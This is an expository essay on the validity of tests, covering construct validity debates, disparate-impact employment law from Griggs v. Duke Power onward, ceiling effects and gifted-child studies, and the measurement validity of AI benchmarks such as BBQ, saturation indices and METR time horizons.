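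So the kind of content matters at least as much as the skill. But memory could have failed the second check because of noise. If the social memory test had a reliability of 0.5 and the social vocabulary test had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for unreliability would raise 0.31 to 0.44 and 0.35 to 0.39, and memory would pass.

The same figures can also be used to test whether social intelligence is a separate trait, by treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods of measuring it. The three social tests correlate with one another at only 0.28 on average, but at 0.33 with abstract tests of a different skill, so the table gives no evidence of a separate social intelligence. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the tester wants to measure.

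### Messick and the consequences of testing

Cronbach and Meehl had presented construct validity as one of four kinds of validity. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that it was the only kind, and that correlations with a criterion and checks of a test's content are evidence for it. Even an employer who only wants to predict performance has to ask what supervisors' ratings of performance measure.

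Messick (1987) went further in *Validity*, and then in an influential handbook chapter of 1989. He thought that interpreting test scores and acting on them each had to be justified by both evidence and consequences. His later article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* criticises the traditional view for ignoring the social consequences of using scores.

This mattered in California, where schools used IQ tests to place Black children in classes for pupils with intellectual disabilities, reasoning that children who scored below 75 couldn't benefit from ordinary lessons, until a court stopped them in 1972. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) recounts that the classes taught social skills and grooming more than academic subjects, and that the pupils suffered shame and ridicule. Even if the test measured intelligence well, the schools still needed evidence that these children would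 learn more in the special classes.

Critics reply that this confuses a test's accuracy with how the test is used. A blood test doesn't become less accurate because an insurer uses it to turn away customers. Shepard answers that a test's purpose determines its design from the start. A placement test has to be precise near the cut-off score, while a test for comparing school systems has to cover material that all of them teach. Shepard's argument is convincing for the uses the designers intended. It is less clear that a harmful use nobody planned should count against the test's validity and not just against the person who misused it.

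The profession mostly sided with Messick. The recommendations of 1954 grew into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and *History of the Standards* lists the editions. According to Shepard, the courts influenced the change, including the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1971 that an employer's test must fit the job. Under the current edition, from 2014, validity depends on how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so it makes no sense to call a test valid without naming both. AERA and NCME, two of the three associations behind the *Standards*, were still discussing a revision with their members in 2026.

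### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, and validation is research to find out whether the test has it. On this definition the mercury thermometer was already valid before physicists had a theory of heat, because warmth made the mercury expand whether or not anyone could explain it.

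The definition is hard for intelligence tests to meet. If Thomson was right, g is a tally of many separate elements in the mind. IQ scores could still fit Spearman's equations and predict school marks, but no single general ability would cause them, so no test could validly measure one.

Shepard objects that scores have several causes, which the definition doesn't require anyone to separate. A child's score, for example, may depend on both intelligence and practice with similar questions. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a test could be valid in their sense and still be unreliable, biased or bad at predicting, but they would use other terms for those faults. Shepard thinks narrowing "valid" to this technical meaning would mislead the public, because psychologists have already taught courts, schools and parents that a valid test is adequate for its purpose.

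Neither reply refutes the causal idea. One could be answered by changing the definition to ask how much of the variation in scores the attribute causes. The other is about who gets to use the word "valid". A school choosing a reading test can ignore the metaphysics and look for evidence that the test works for its pupils. But a psychologist who says that people solve problems because they have high general ability has made a causal claim, and correlations alone can't show whether it is true.

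### What 56 benchmarks seem to measure

AI researchers began asking these questions of benchmarks much later. For *Measuring what matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks lacked a clear or agreed definition of what they were meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark with these gaps in its paper may still rank models sensibly.

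Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Because benchmark makers describe their aims inconsistently, Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks under 11 labels of their own. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with answer-format problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

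Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, but most agreed about as well with capability benchmarks under other labels, so they showed convergence without discrimination. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. For instance, some pairs labelled as measuring bias ranked the models in unrelated or opposite orders. The benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, since "bias" may cover several separate things.

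Desai and colleagues also checked individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they used an item response formula to predict answers they had held back, first giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should raise the AUC:

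| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark look no more different than two reasoning benchmarks do. The clear exception is refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. But the large gain doesn't establish two separate traits, because the formula can't represent an inverse relationship with a single ability. A general tendency to refuse, which raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other, could produce the same gain.

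The wide range of model sizes could also explain the result for knowledge and reasoning, even if the two are different. The open models in the sample had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide makes almost all capability scores rise together. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed older and newer models separately, but they didn't remove the general factor. Removing it might reveal smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

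### Shared format and mislabelled benchmarks

Desai and colleagues also found method effects. The gender and race sections of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more similarly than BBQ's gender section and another benchmark's gender section did. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether another language model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label disappeared.

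The regression only partly resembles Campbell and Fiske's design, which requires measuring every trait by every method. Nobody planned the existing benchmarks that way, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of a benchmark's format from the effect of its subject.

The most useful finding for a buyer is that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This score is often the only bias result that developers report for new models. The correlation may be explained by items like the one in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both count as the same error in the accuracy score.

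Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, also looked more like a test of knowledge, by a margin of 0.14. This result is weaker because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing a high correlation in the same data they then used to test it, whereas the hypothesis about BBQ came from earlier research. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, the DecodingTrust-Fair hypothesis needs to be tested on a new set of models.

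### Networks and item-level results for AI

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that the philosopher Timo Freiesleben has proposed building nomological networks for AI capabilities. A network for mathematical reasoning might predict that a model's accuracy falls as problems need more steps, stays the same when the names in a problem change, and rises on unfamiliar problems after training that improves reasoning. Evaluators can test many such predictions in an afternoon, whereas Cronbach and Meehl had to wait for years of separate studies. It is harder to get researchers to agree on the predictions before they see the scores.

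Reynolds points out that even a good network wouldn't show that a product works. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or made-up content, on the grounds that the tools looked up real documents. An evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A law firm also needs to know whether its lawyers catch the errors, and a model's reasoning score is weak evidence of that.

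Many of these checks require each model's answer to each question, but evaluators routinely discard the answers after calculating a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be standard practice. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. With only 11 models, the standard error of an item's pass rate can reach 15 percentage points, which is too large to judge most individual items.

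Publishing the questions also makes contamination more likely. Evaluators could avoid this by releasing only which items each model got right, and other researchers could still calculate correlations like those of Desai and colleagues. But finding out why BBQ behaves like a reasoning test required reading its questions. As a compromise, evaluators could keep the questions private while a benchmark is in use, let outside researchers inspect them under an agreement, and publish them when they retire the benchmark.

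## Griggs v. Duke Power and the rule that a test must fit the job

A benchmark maker can publish a ranking of AI models without showing what the scores measure. But since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, American employers have had to show that a hiring test is related to the job if it screens out one racial group much more often than another.

### The Dan River plant

Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company employed Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Since 1955 it had also required a high school diploma from anyone it hired into the other departments.

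Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on July 2, 1965. On that day Duke Power began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to have a diploma and pass two aptitude tests. It stopped reserving the better departments for white workers but began requiring a diploma to transfer out of Labor. From September, existing employees without a diploma could qualify to transfer by passing the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would not have passed. Applicants to the Labor Department took the Revised Beta, a descendant of the army's test for recruits who couldn't read.

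Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued Duke Power. The pass rates in the Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, come from outside the plant. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. In the 1960 census, 34% of North Carolina's white men and 12% of its Black men had finished high school.

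All eight justices who took part ruled for the employees. Duke Power had never studied whether either requirement predicted how well people worked. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the quality of the workforce. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that good intentions don't save a requirement that holds back a minority and has no demonstrated link to the work, and that a test has to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

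The Court noted that white employees without diplomas were doing their jobs well and were promoted at about the same rate as white employees with diplomas. This is good evidence that the jobs didn't require a diploma. It is weaker evidence against the tests, because a test can predict who will do better even if most people who fail it would do well enough. But the company was responsible for comparing test scores with job performance, and it had not done so.

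Duke Power also argued that Congress had expressly allowed any "professionally developed ability test". Senator John Tower had proposed an amendment to that effect, and its opponents objected that it would protect a test "whether it was a good test or not". The Senate voted it down, then accepted a version that excluded tests "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The EEOC interpreted this version as permitting only job-related tests, and the Court agreed.

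### What each side has to prove

A lawsuit of this kind now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it excludes a disproportionate share of a group that Title VII protects.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on the group.

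The first two steps come from *Griggs* and the third from *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). In 1989 the Court weakened the second step. Employers only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and workers had to persuade the court that the reason wasn't good enough. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 put the burden of persuasion back on employers and wrote all three steps into the statute, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts. Congress kept the requirement that workers identify the specific practice that harmed them.

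The 1991 Act also banned an easy way to avoid a disparate impact, which was to adjust test scores by race. The US Employment Service had been ranking job applicants against others in their own racial group, much as Wechsler scored people against others their age.

### Half a day at the paper mill

*Albemarle* also addressed how good the employer's evidence has to be. A paper mill in North Carolina used the Wonderlic and Revised Beta tests. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day there and designed a study for mill officials to run. The officials compared the test scores of 105 employees, in ten groups of jobs, with supervisors' opinions of who did the job better.

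The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody knew what the supervisors had meant by "better". The employees studied were experienced and almost all white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and Black. The results were also inconsistent. The Wonderlic had two supposedly interchangeable forms, yet in four of the job groups only one form correlated significantly with the ratings.

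Chance could easily have produced those mixed results. The groups averaged about ten people each, and with ten people a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the true correlation had been 0.5 in every group, a group of ten would have failed to show a significant result about 70% of the time. The mill's study was therefore too small to show either that the tests worked or that they worked for some jobs and not for others.

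### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers should validate a test that has a disparate impact. An employer could use criterion, content or construct evidence, a distinction psychologists had drawn in the 1950s. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of a disparate impact if one group's pass rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

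In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotion to lieutenant in its fire department:

| Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |

Four fifths of 58.1% is 46.5%. To reach it, nine Black candidates and seven Hispanic candidates would have had to pass.

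The rule is unreliable for small groups. On the city's exam for captain, 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64%) and 3 of 8 Black candidates passed (37.5%), a ratio of 0.59. If two more Black candidates had passed, the ratio would have been 0.98. For this reason, the Guidelines let agencies disregard a low ratio that is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

The ratio also depends on the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart. If the pass mark is the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 16% of the other pass, which gives a ratio of 0.32. If the pass mark is two standard deviations lower, the pass rates are 98% and 84%. The ratio is then 0.86, which satisfies the rule, although the lower-scoring group fails about seven times as often. An employer can therefore satisfy the rule by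 lowering the pass mark, without improving the test.

### New Haven discards its results

New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' test because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them white, sued instead. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that because the city had acted on the basis of race, it needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost the lawsuit it feared.

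The pass rates in *Ricci* were enough to show a disparate impact, but not that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good, less discriminatory alternative. The exam's designers had interviewed fire officers and ridden along with them to learn what the jobs required, and the city had no strong evidence of such an alternative. After *Ricci*, an employer can't drop a test just because it dislikes the racial pattern of the results. The ruling arguably made validation more valuable, since good evidence that a test fits the job helps an employer defend against claims of either disparate impact or intentional discrimination.

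### Did the rule improve testing or discourage it?

Defenders of the rule think it made employers check tests that they would otherwise have adopted on a hunch, as Duke Power had. The paper mill commissioned its study only once a trial was approaching. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reports that employers relied on the Guidelines for decades to validate their hiring and promotion practices. This suggests that the law changed what employers did. It is less clear that their tests improved, and the mill's hurried study is a reason for doubt.

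Critics think the rule made useful tests too expensive and too risky. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance, and mentions a popular 192-page manual on the Guidelines. According to an article in the National Law Review, these requirements make testing programmes costly and hard to defend. The count of 34 exaggerates the burden somewhat, because it includes averages, standard deviations, and any corrections for unreliability or range restriction, which a competent study would report anyway.

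Sample size is a bigger obstacle. An employer needs about 85 people in comparable jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. With 30 people, the chance is about one in three. The Guidelines let employers use a study from elsewhere or pool their data, but employers have to show that the jobs are similar enough.

Neither argument establishes what employers did when they gave up a test. If they fell back on informal interviews, hiring may have become less accurate without becoming fairer. The economists David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) studied the opposite change at a retail chain that replaced informal screening with a computerised personality test in 1,363 stores. The median new employee stayed at least 10% longer. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet the share of minority hires didn't measurably change, perhaps because informal screening already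 picked up similar differences. The critics can fairly say that a rule discouraging such a test does harm. But the study covered only one chain and a personality test, and racial gaps are usually larger on intelligence tests.

### The law since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the order aims to end disparate-impact liability wherever the government can. The law firm Epstein Becker Green recounts that the EEOC then decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints.

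On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. It argues that a rule based on unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, and cites New Haven as an example. Under its interpretation, aptitude tests and diploma requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer loses only if a practice has no plausible connection to the job.

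Duke Power imposed those same two requirements, and a vice president's belief that they would improve the workforce might well count as a plausible connection. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and had introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are accurate, but the Court expressly assumed in its decision that the company did not intend to discriminate. The Office's presumption also fits badly with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related. The strongest support for the presumption may be a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar rule in voting law.

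The opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue. But the Guidelines are being withdrawn. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, but there was no news of a final rule by early December. OPM, the agency that manages federal hiring, has already deleted the Guidelines from its regulations but still requires hiring practices to be job-related. The National Law Review notes that after withdrawal, employers would still have to prove that a test fits the job, but would lose the accepted method of proving it.

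*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the Court will review an admissions policy at four selective schools in Maryland. The justices will decide whether people who claim a race-neutral policy was meant to harm their group must also show that it harmed the group disproportionately. Because the case concerns intentional discrimination, it may not change *Griggs*, though Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it could affect employment law.

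### When AI gives the test

An AI system that scores job applicants is a selection procedure, so *Griggs* applies to it directly. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the rule on this ground in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that an AI screener can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that it should still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

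Some newer rules cover group differences in selection rates but not whether a test fits the job. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate as a share of the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts performance, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well on the audit.

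### When AI takes the test

AI evaluations are different because the system being tested is a product and has no right to a fair chance. The people who need protection are those who buy it, use it or live with its effects. The most developed rules are in the European Union's AI Act.

Makers of systems for high-risk uses, which include recruitment, must achieve a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as a case of benchmarks deciding what may be sold. That slightly overstates the rule, since the Act only tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. But a maker does need some evidence tied to the intended use, and this requirement comes closest to *Griggs*.

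General-purpose models, such as large language models, have no single intended use. Their providers must document how they tested the models and what they found. Stricter duties apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

| | *Griggs* and the 1991 Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
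|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A test excludes one group disproportionately | Training passes the threshold, or the Commission designates the model |
| Who supplies the evidence | The employer | The provider |
| What the evidence must cover | Whether the test fits the job | Serious risks from the model, and how to reduce them |
| Who can challenge it | Workers, in court | Mainly the Commission |

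Both sets of rules put the burden on whoever has the data and benefits from the decision. The case for this is stronger with AI. An employer with a bad test loses good workers, so it has some reason to want a better one. But a developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities may find it easier to release the model if the test misses them. To rely on a low score, the developer should have to show that its testers tried hard to bring out the ability and that the test could have detected it.

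The Act requires evaluations that follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This resembles Senator Tower's "professionally developed" tests, because a protocol can be standard among experts without anyone having shown that it measures the risk in question. Branford and Kraft note that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found no reported construct validation for just under half. Most of those benchmarks weren't tests for systemic risk, so the proportion may be different for tests that are. The Act's code of practice, published in 2025, partly addresses this problem by asking for evaluations whose results are reproducible and hold outside the test setting. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply.

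None of these provisions requires a developer to show that a high reasoning score is relevant to a customer's purchase. False advertising law comes closest. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had developed the model to work on academic writing. It ordered Workado to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. A developer that reports a correct benchmark score and lets customers draw their own conclusions is much harder to challenge, so customers who want to know whether the score is relevant to their work will usually have to test the model on that work themselves.

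## Testing twelve-year-olds with the SAT to measure ability above a test's ceiling

Duke Power set its pass marks near the median for high school graduates. A test for that purpose needs many questions of medium difficulty and gains little from questions that only one graduate in a thousand can solve. Such a test has a ceiling effect for very able people, because nearly all of them answer nearly every question correctly and their scores no longer show who is better.

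### How much error a near-perfect score contains

Suppose a test has 50 equally hard questions, and an average person has an even chance of answering each one correctly. Fay is 2 standard deviations above average in ability (an IQ of 130) and Gus is 3 above (an IQ of 145). Under the item response formula, with a discrimination of 1.7 and no guessing, Fay has a 96.8% chance on each question and Gus has a 99.4% chance. They will both score 48 or more about 78% of the time. Fay will tie with Gus or beat him about 29% of the time, even though his ability is a standard deviation higher.

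The table compares this test with one whose questions are all 2.5 standard deviations harder. The error is the approximate standard error of the ability estimate, in IQ points.

| | Ordinary test: expected score | Error | Harder test: expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 25 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Fay | 48.4 | 7 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Gus | 49.7 | 16 | 35 | 2.7 |

The error is large at the top because each question changes the estimate so much there. On the ordinary test, going from 25 to 26 right answers raises the estimated IQ by 0.7 points, and going from 48 to 49 raises it by 6.3. A careless slip therefore lowers Fay's estimate about nine times as much as an average person's. If she gets all 50 right, the formula sets no upper limit on her ability.

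### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 Terman set out to find the brightest schoolchildren in California and follow them through life. Teachers nominated pupils, and testers eventually selected about 1,500, most of them with IQs of 140 or more. The children were generally taller and healthier than others, although many people at the time expected bright children to be sickly and odd. Most went on to have successful careers.

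The study is also famous for rejecting William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who took the tests as boys and scored too low. Both later won Nobel Prizes in physics, while none of the children Terman selected won one.

This is weaker evidence against the test than it sounds. Suppose one in 1,000 children above the cut-off would go on to win a Nobel Prize, which is a very high rate. A group of 1,500 would then produce 1.5 winners on average, but none 22% of the time. Scores near a cut-off also depend partly on luck. If the test had a reliability of 0.9, a child who would average 142 over many sittings would score below 140 in about a third of them. Terman's scale was also heavily verbal, which probably put future physicists at a disadvantage.

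The scale's ceiling was a separate problem. A child who passed every item in the 1916 version had a mental age of 19½, so the highest possible IQ was 195 for a ten-year-old but only 150 for a thirteen-year-old.

The psychologist Leta Hollingworth looked for even rarer cases and described twelve in *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942). These were ratio IQs, so a seven-year-old could reach 180 by doing as well as an average child of about twelve and a half. On a deviation scale with a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 20 million scores 180. Hollingworth worked mostly around New York, which didn't have nearly enough children to supply twelve such cases, so although the children were clearly exceptional, their scores can't be used to work out how rare their ability was.

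### Stanley borrows a test from older students

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, realised that an existing test for older students, the SAT, was hard enough to use with gifted children. The SAT is meant for 17- and 18-year-olds applying to college. Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971 and held his first talent search the next year.

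Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe the search's two steps. Children took the standardised tests that their schools gave in seventh or eighth grade, and Stanley's team invited those in the top few percent to take the SAT. Their scores, which had bunched together at the top of the school tests, spread out along the SAT's scale from 200 to 800. A score of 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal before age 13 put a child in the top 1 in 10,000. By the mid-2000s, more than 200,000 young Americans a year were taking part in such searches.

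The top 1% covers a wide range of ability. On a bell curve, it starts at an IQ of 135, and the top 1 in 10,000 starts at 156. That 21-point gap is as large as the gap between IQs of 100 and 121.

The SAT probably doesn't measure quite the same thing at 12 as at 17. Most older students have had lessons in the algebra and geometry it covers, so their scores partly reflect how well they learned that material. Stanley argued that a twelve-year-old who hasn't had those lessons must work out the answers by reasoning. That may be true of most children, but not of one who has learned the material from a good tutor.

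### What happened to the children

*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) covers more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts. Among 1,975 people from the top 1%, about a quarter had a doctorate by their early thirties, compared with about 2% of American adults. Among 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000, 44% had one by age 38. The two groups grew up at slightly different times and qualified for the study in different ways, but the gap of 19 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

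Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2005) also split the top 1% into quarters by their SAT mathematics scores at about age 13. Twenty years later, people in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to have doctorates, patents and high incomes. This counts against the popular idea that ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. Researchers could not have tested that idea with an exam on which everyone in the top 1% got nearly full marks.

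The patent totals are impressive, but they don't show how many participants held patents. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by a former participant, gives a total of 681 patents after four decades for two cohorts of 1,650 people combined. That averages 0.4 patents each, but a few prolific inventors could account for most of them. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports that 9% of 259 people at the 1-in-10,000 level from Duke University's talent search held patents by age 40, and that 37% had doctorates.

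### Selection, narrowness and access

The first worry is that these people succeeded because somebody had selected them. In the 10-year follow-up of the top 1 in 10,000, 95% had used some form of acceleration, such as skipping a grade or starting college early. A high SAT score could help a student get these opportunities, so the follow-ups can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of the help that came with the score. The Duke results show that SMPY's weren't unique to one programme, since the doctorate rates of 37% and 44% are within sampling error of each other. But Duke also recruited through a talent search, so its results don't answer the objection. The objection matters much more for claiming that ability was the cause than for predicting who will earn a doctorate.

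The second objection, which SMPY's own data support, is that mathematical and verbal reasoning are too narrow. Researchers tested the spatial ability of 563 participants at 13, then checked more than 30 years later who had patents and publications. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.8% of the variation in these outcomes, and spatial ability added another 7.6%. A search that used only the SAT would have missed some future engineers, much as Terman's search missed Shockley and Alvarez. Adding a spatial test is a sensible response, but it accepts that the SAT alone is too narrow.

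Unequal access is harder to correct for within the study. To take part, a child needed a school that gave the first test and parents who followed up the invitation. The top cohort was 78% white, 20% Asian and 2% other groups, and it had 253 boys and 67 girls. Defenders can point to a Florida school district that placed many more poor and minority children in its gifted programme after it began screening every pupil instead of waiting for parents and teachers to refer them. That suggests the invitations were a large part of the problem, but it doesn't show how the children the talent searches never reached would have turned out.

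Lubinski and Benbow also advocate for gifted children. Vanderbilt University (2014), where they run the study, presents the results as evidence that neglecting gifted children harms society. The follow-ups show that many of these children achieved a lot, but are weaker evidence of how much more they would have achieved with better schooling.

### How many AI benchmarks have hit the ceiling?

AI benchmarks reach their ceilings much faster than tests for people, because the models keep improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score near the highest level observed and too close together to separate reliably.

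Their index uses the gap between the first and fifth models, divided by the standard error of that gap. If this ratio is R, the index is e^(−R²), and 0.7 or more counts as high. The standard error of a score s is

√(s(1 − s) / √n)

where n is the number of questions. The usual formula divides by n itself. Akhtar and colleagues used its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results.

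Using √n instead of n changes the results a great deal. Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the first and fifth models score 98% and 96%. With √n, the gap is 0.59 standard errors and the index is 0.71, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With n, the gap is 4.2 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, which uses n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of them are saturated.

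The index also leaves out half of the definition. It would be just as high if the top five models all scored 30%, even though they would be stuck with most of the test still unsolved.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this trend is weak enough to be chance. The finding that keeping test questions private offers no protection against saturation rests on only four private benchmarks, which is too few to justify publishing a test set.

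Saturation isn't always bad, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. If five models all do a company's bookkeeping almost perfectly, the company can buy the cheapest.

### Measuring models in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a cleverer way to extend the scale. Its testers pay skilled professionals to do software tasks and record how long they take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

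P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 and k = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. (The hours are human hours. The model itself usually works much faster.)

This scale has no maximum in principle, but it can only measure long horizons if the test includes long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an examinee passes almost everything, the estimate depends on a few hard items, as it did for Fay and Gus.

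Time horizons on METR's original plot doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By November METR had added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast but getting harder to measure.

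One problem is that the human times become less reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only successful attempts and has to estimate the time for tasks that no human tester finished. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated speed of progress is more reliable than any model's estimated horizon. The speed estimate could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers.

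Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty, although hours also look like the proper unit that mental age lacked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

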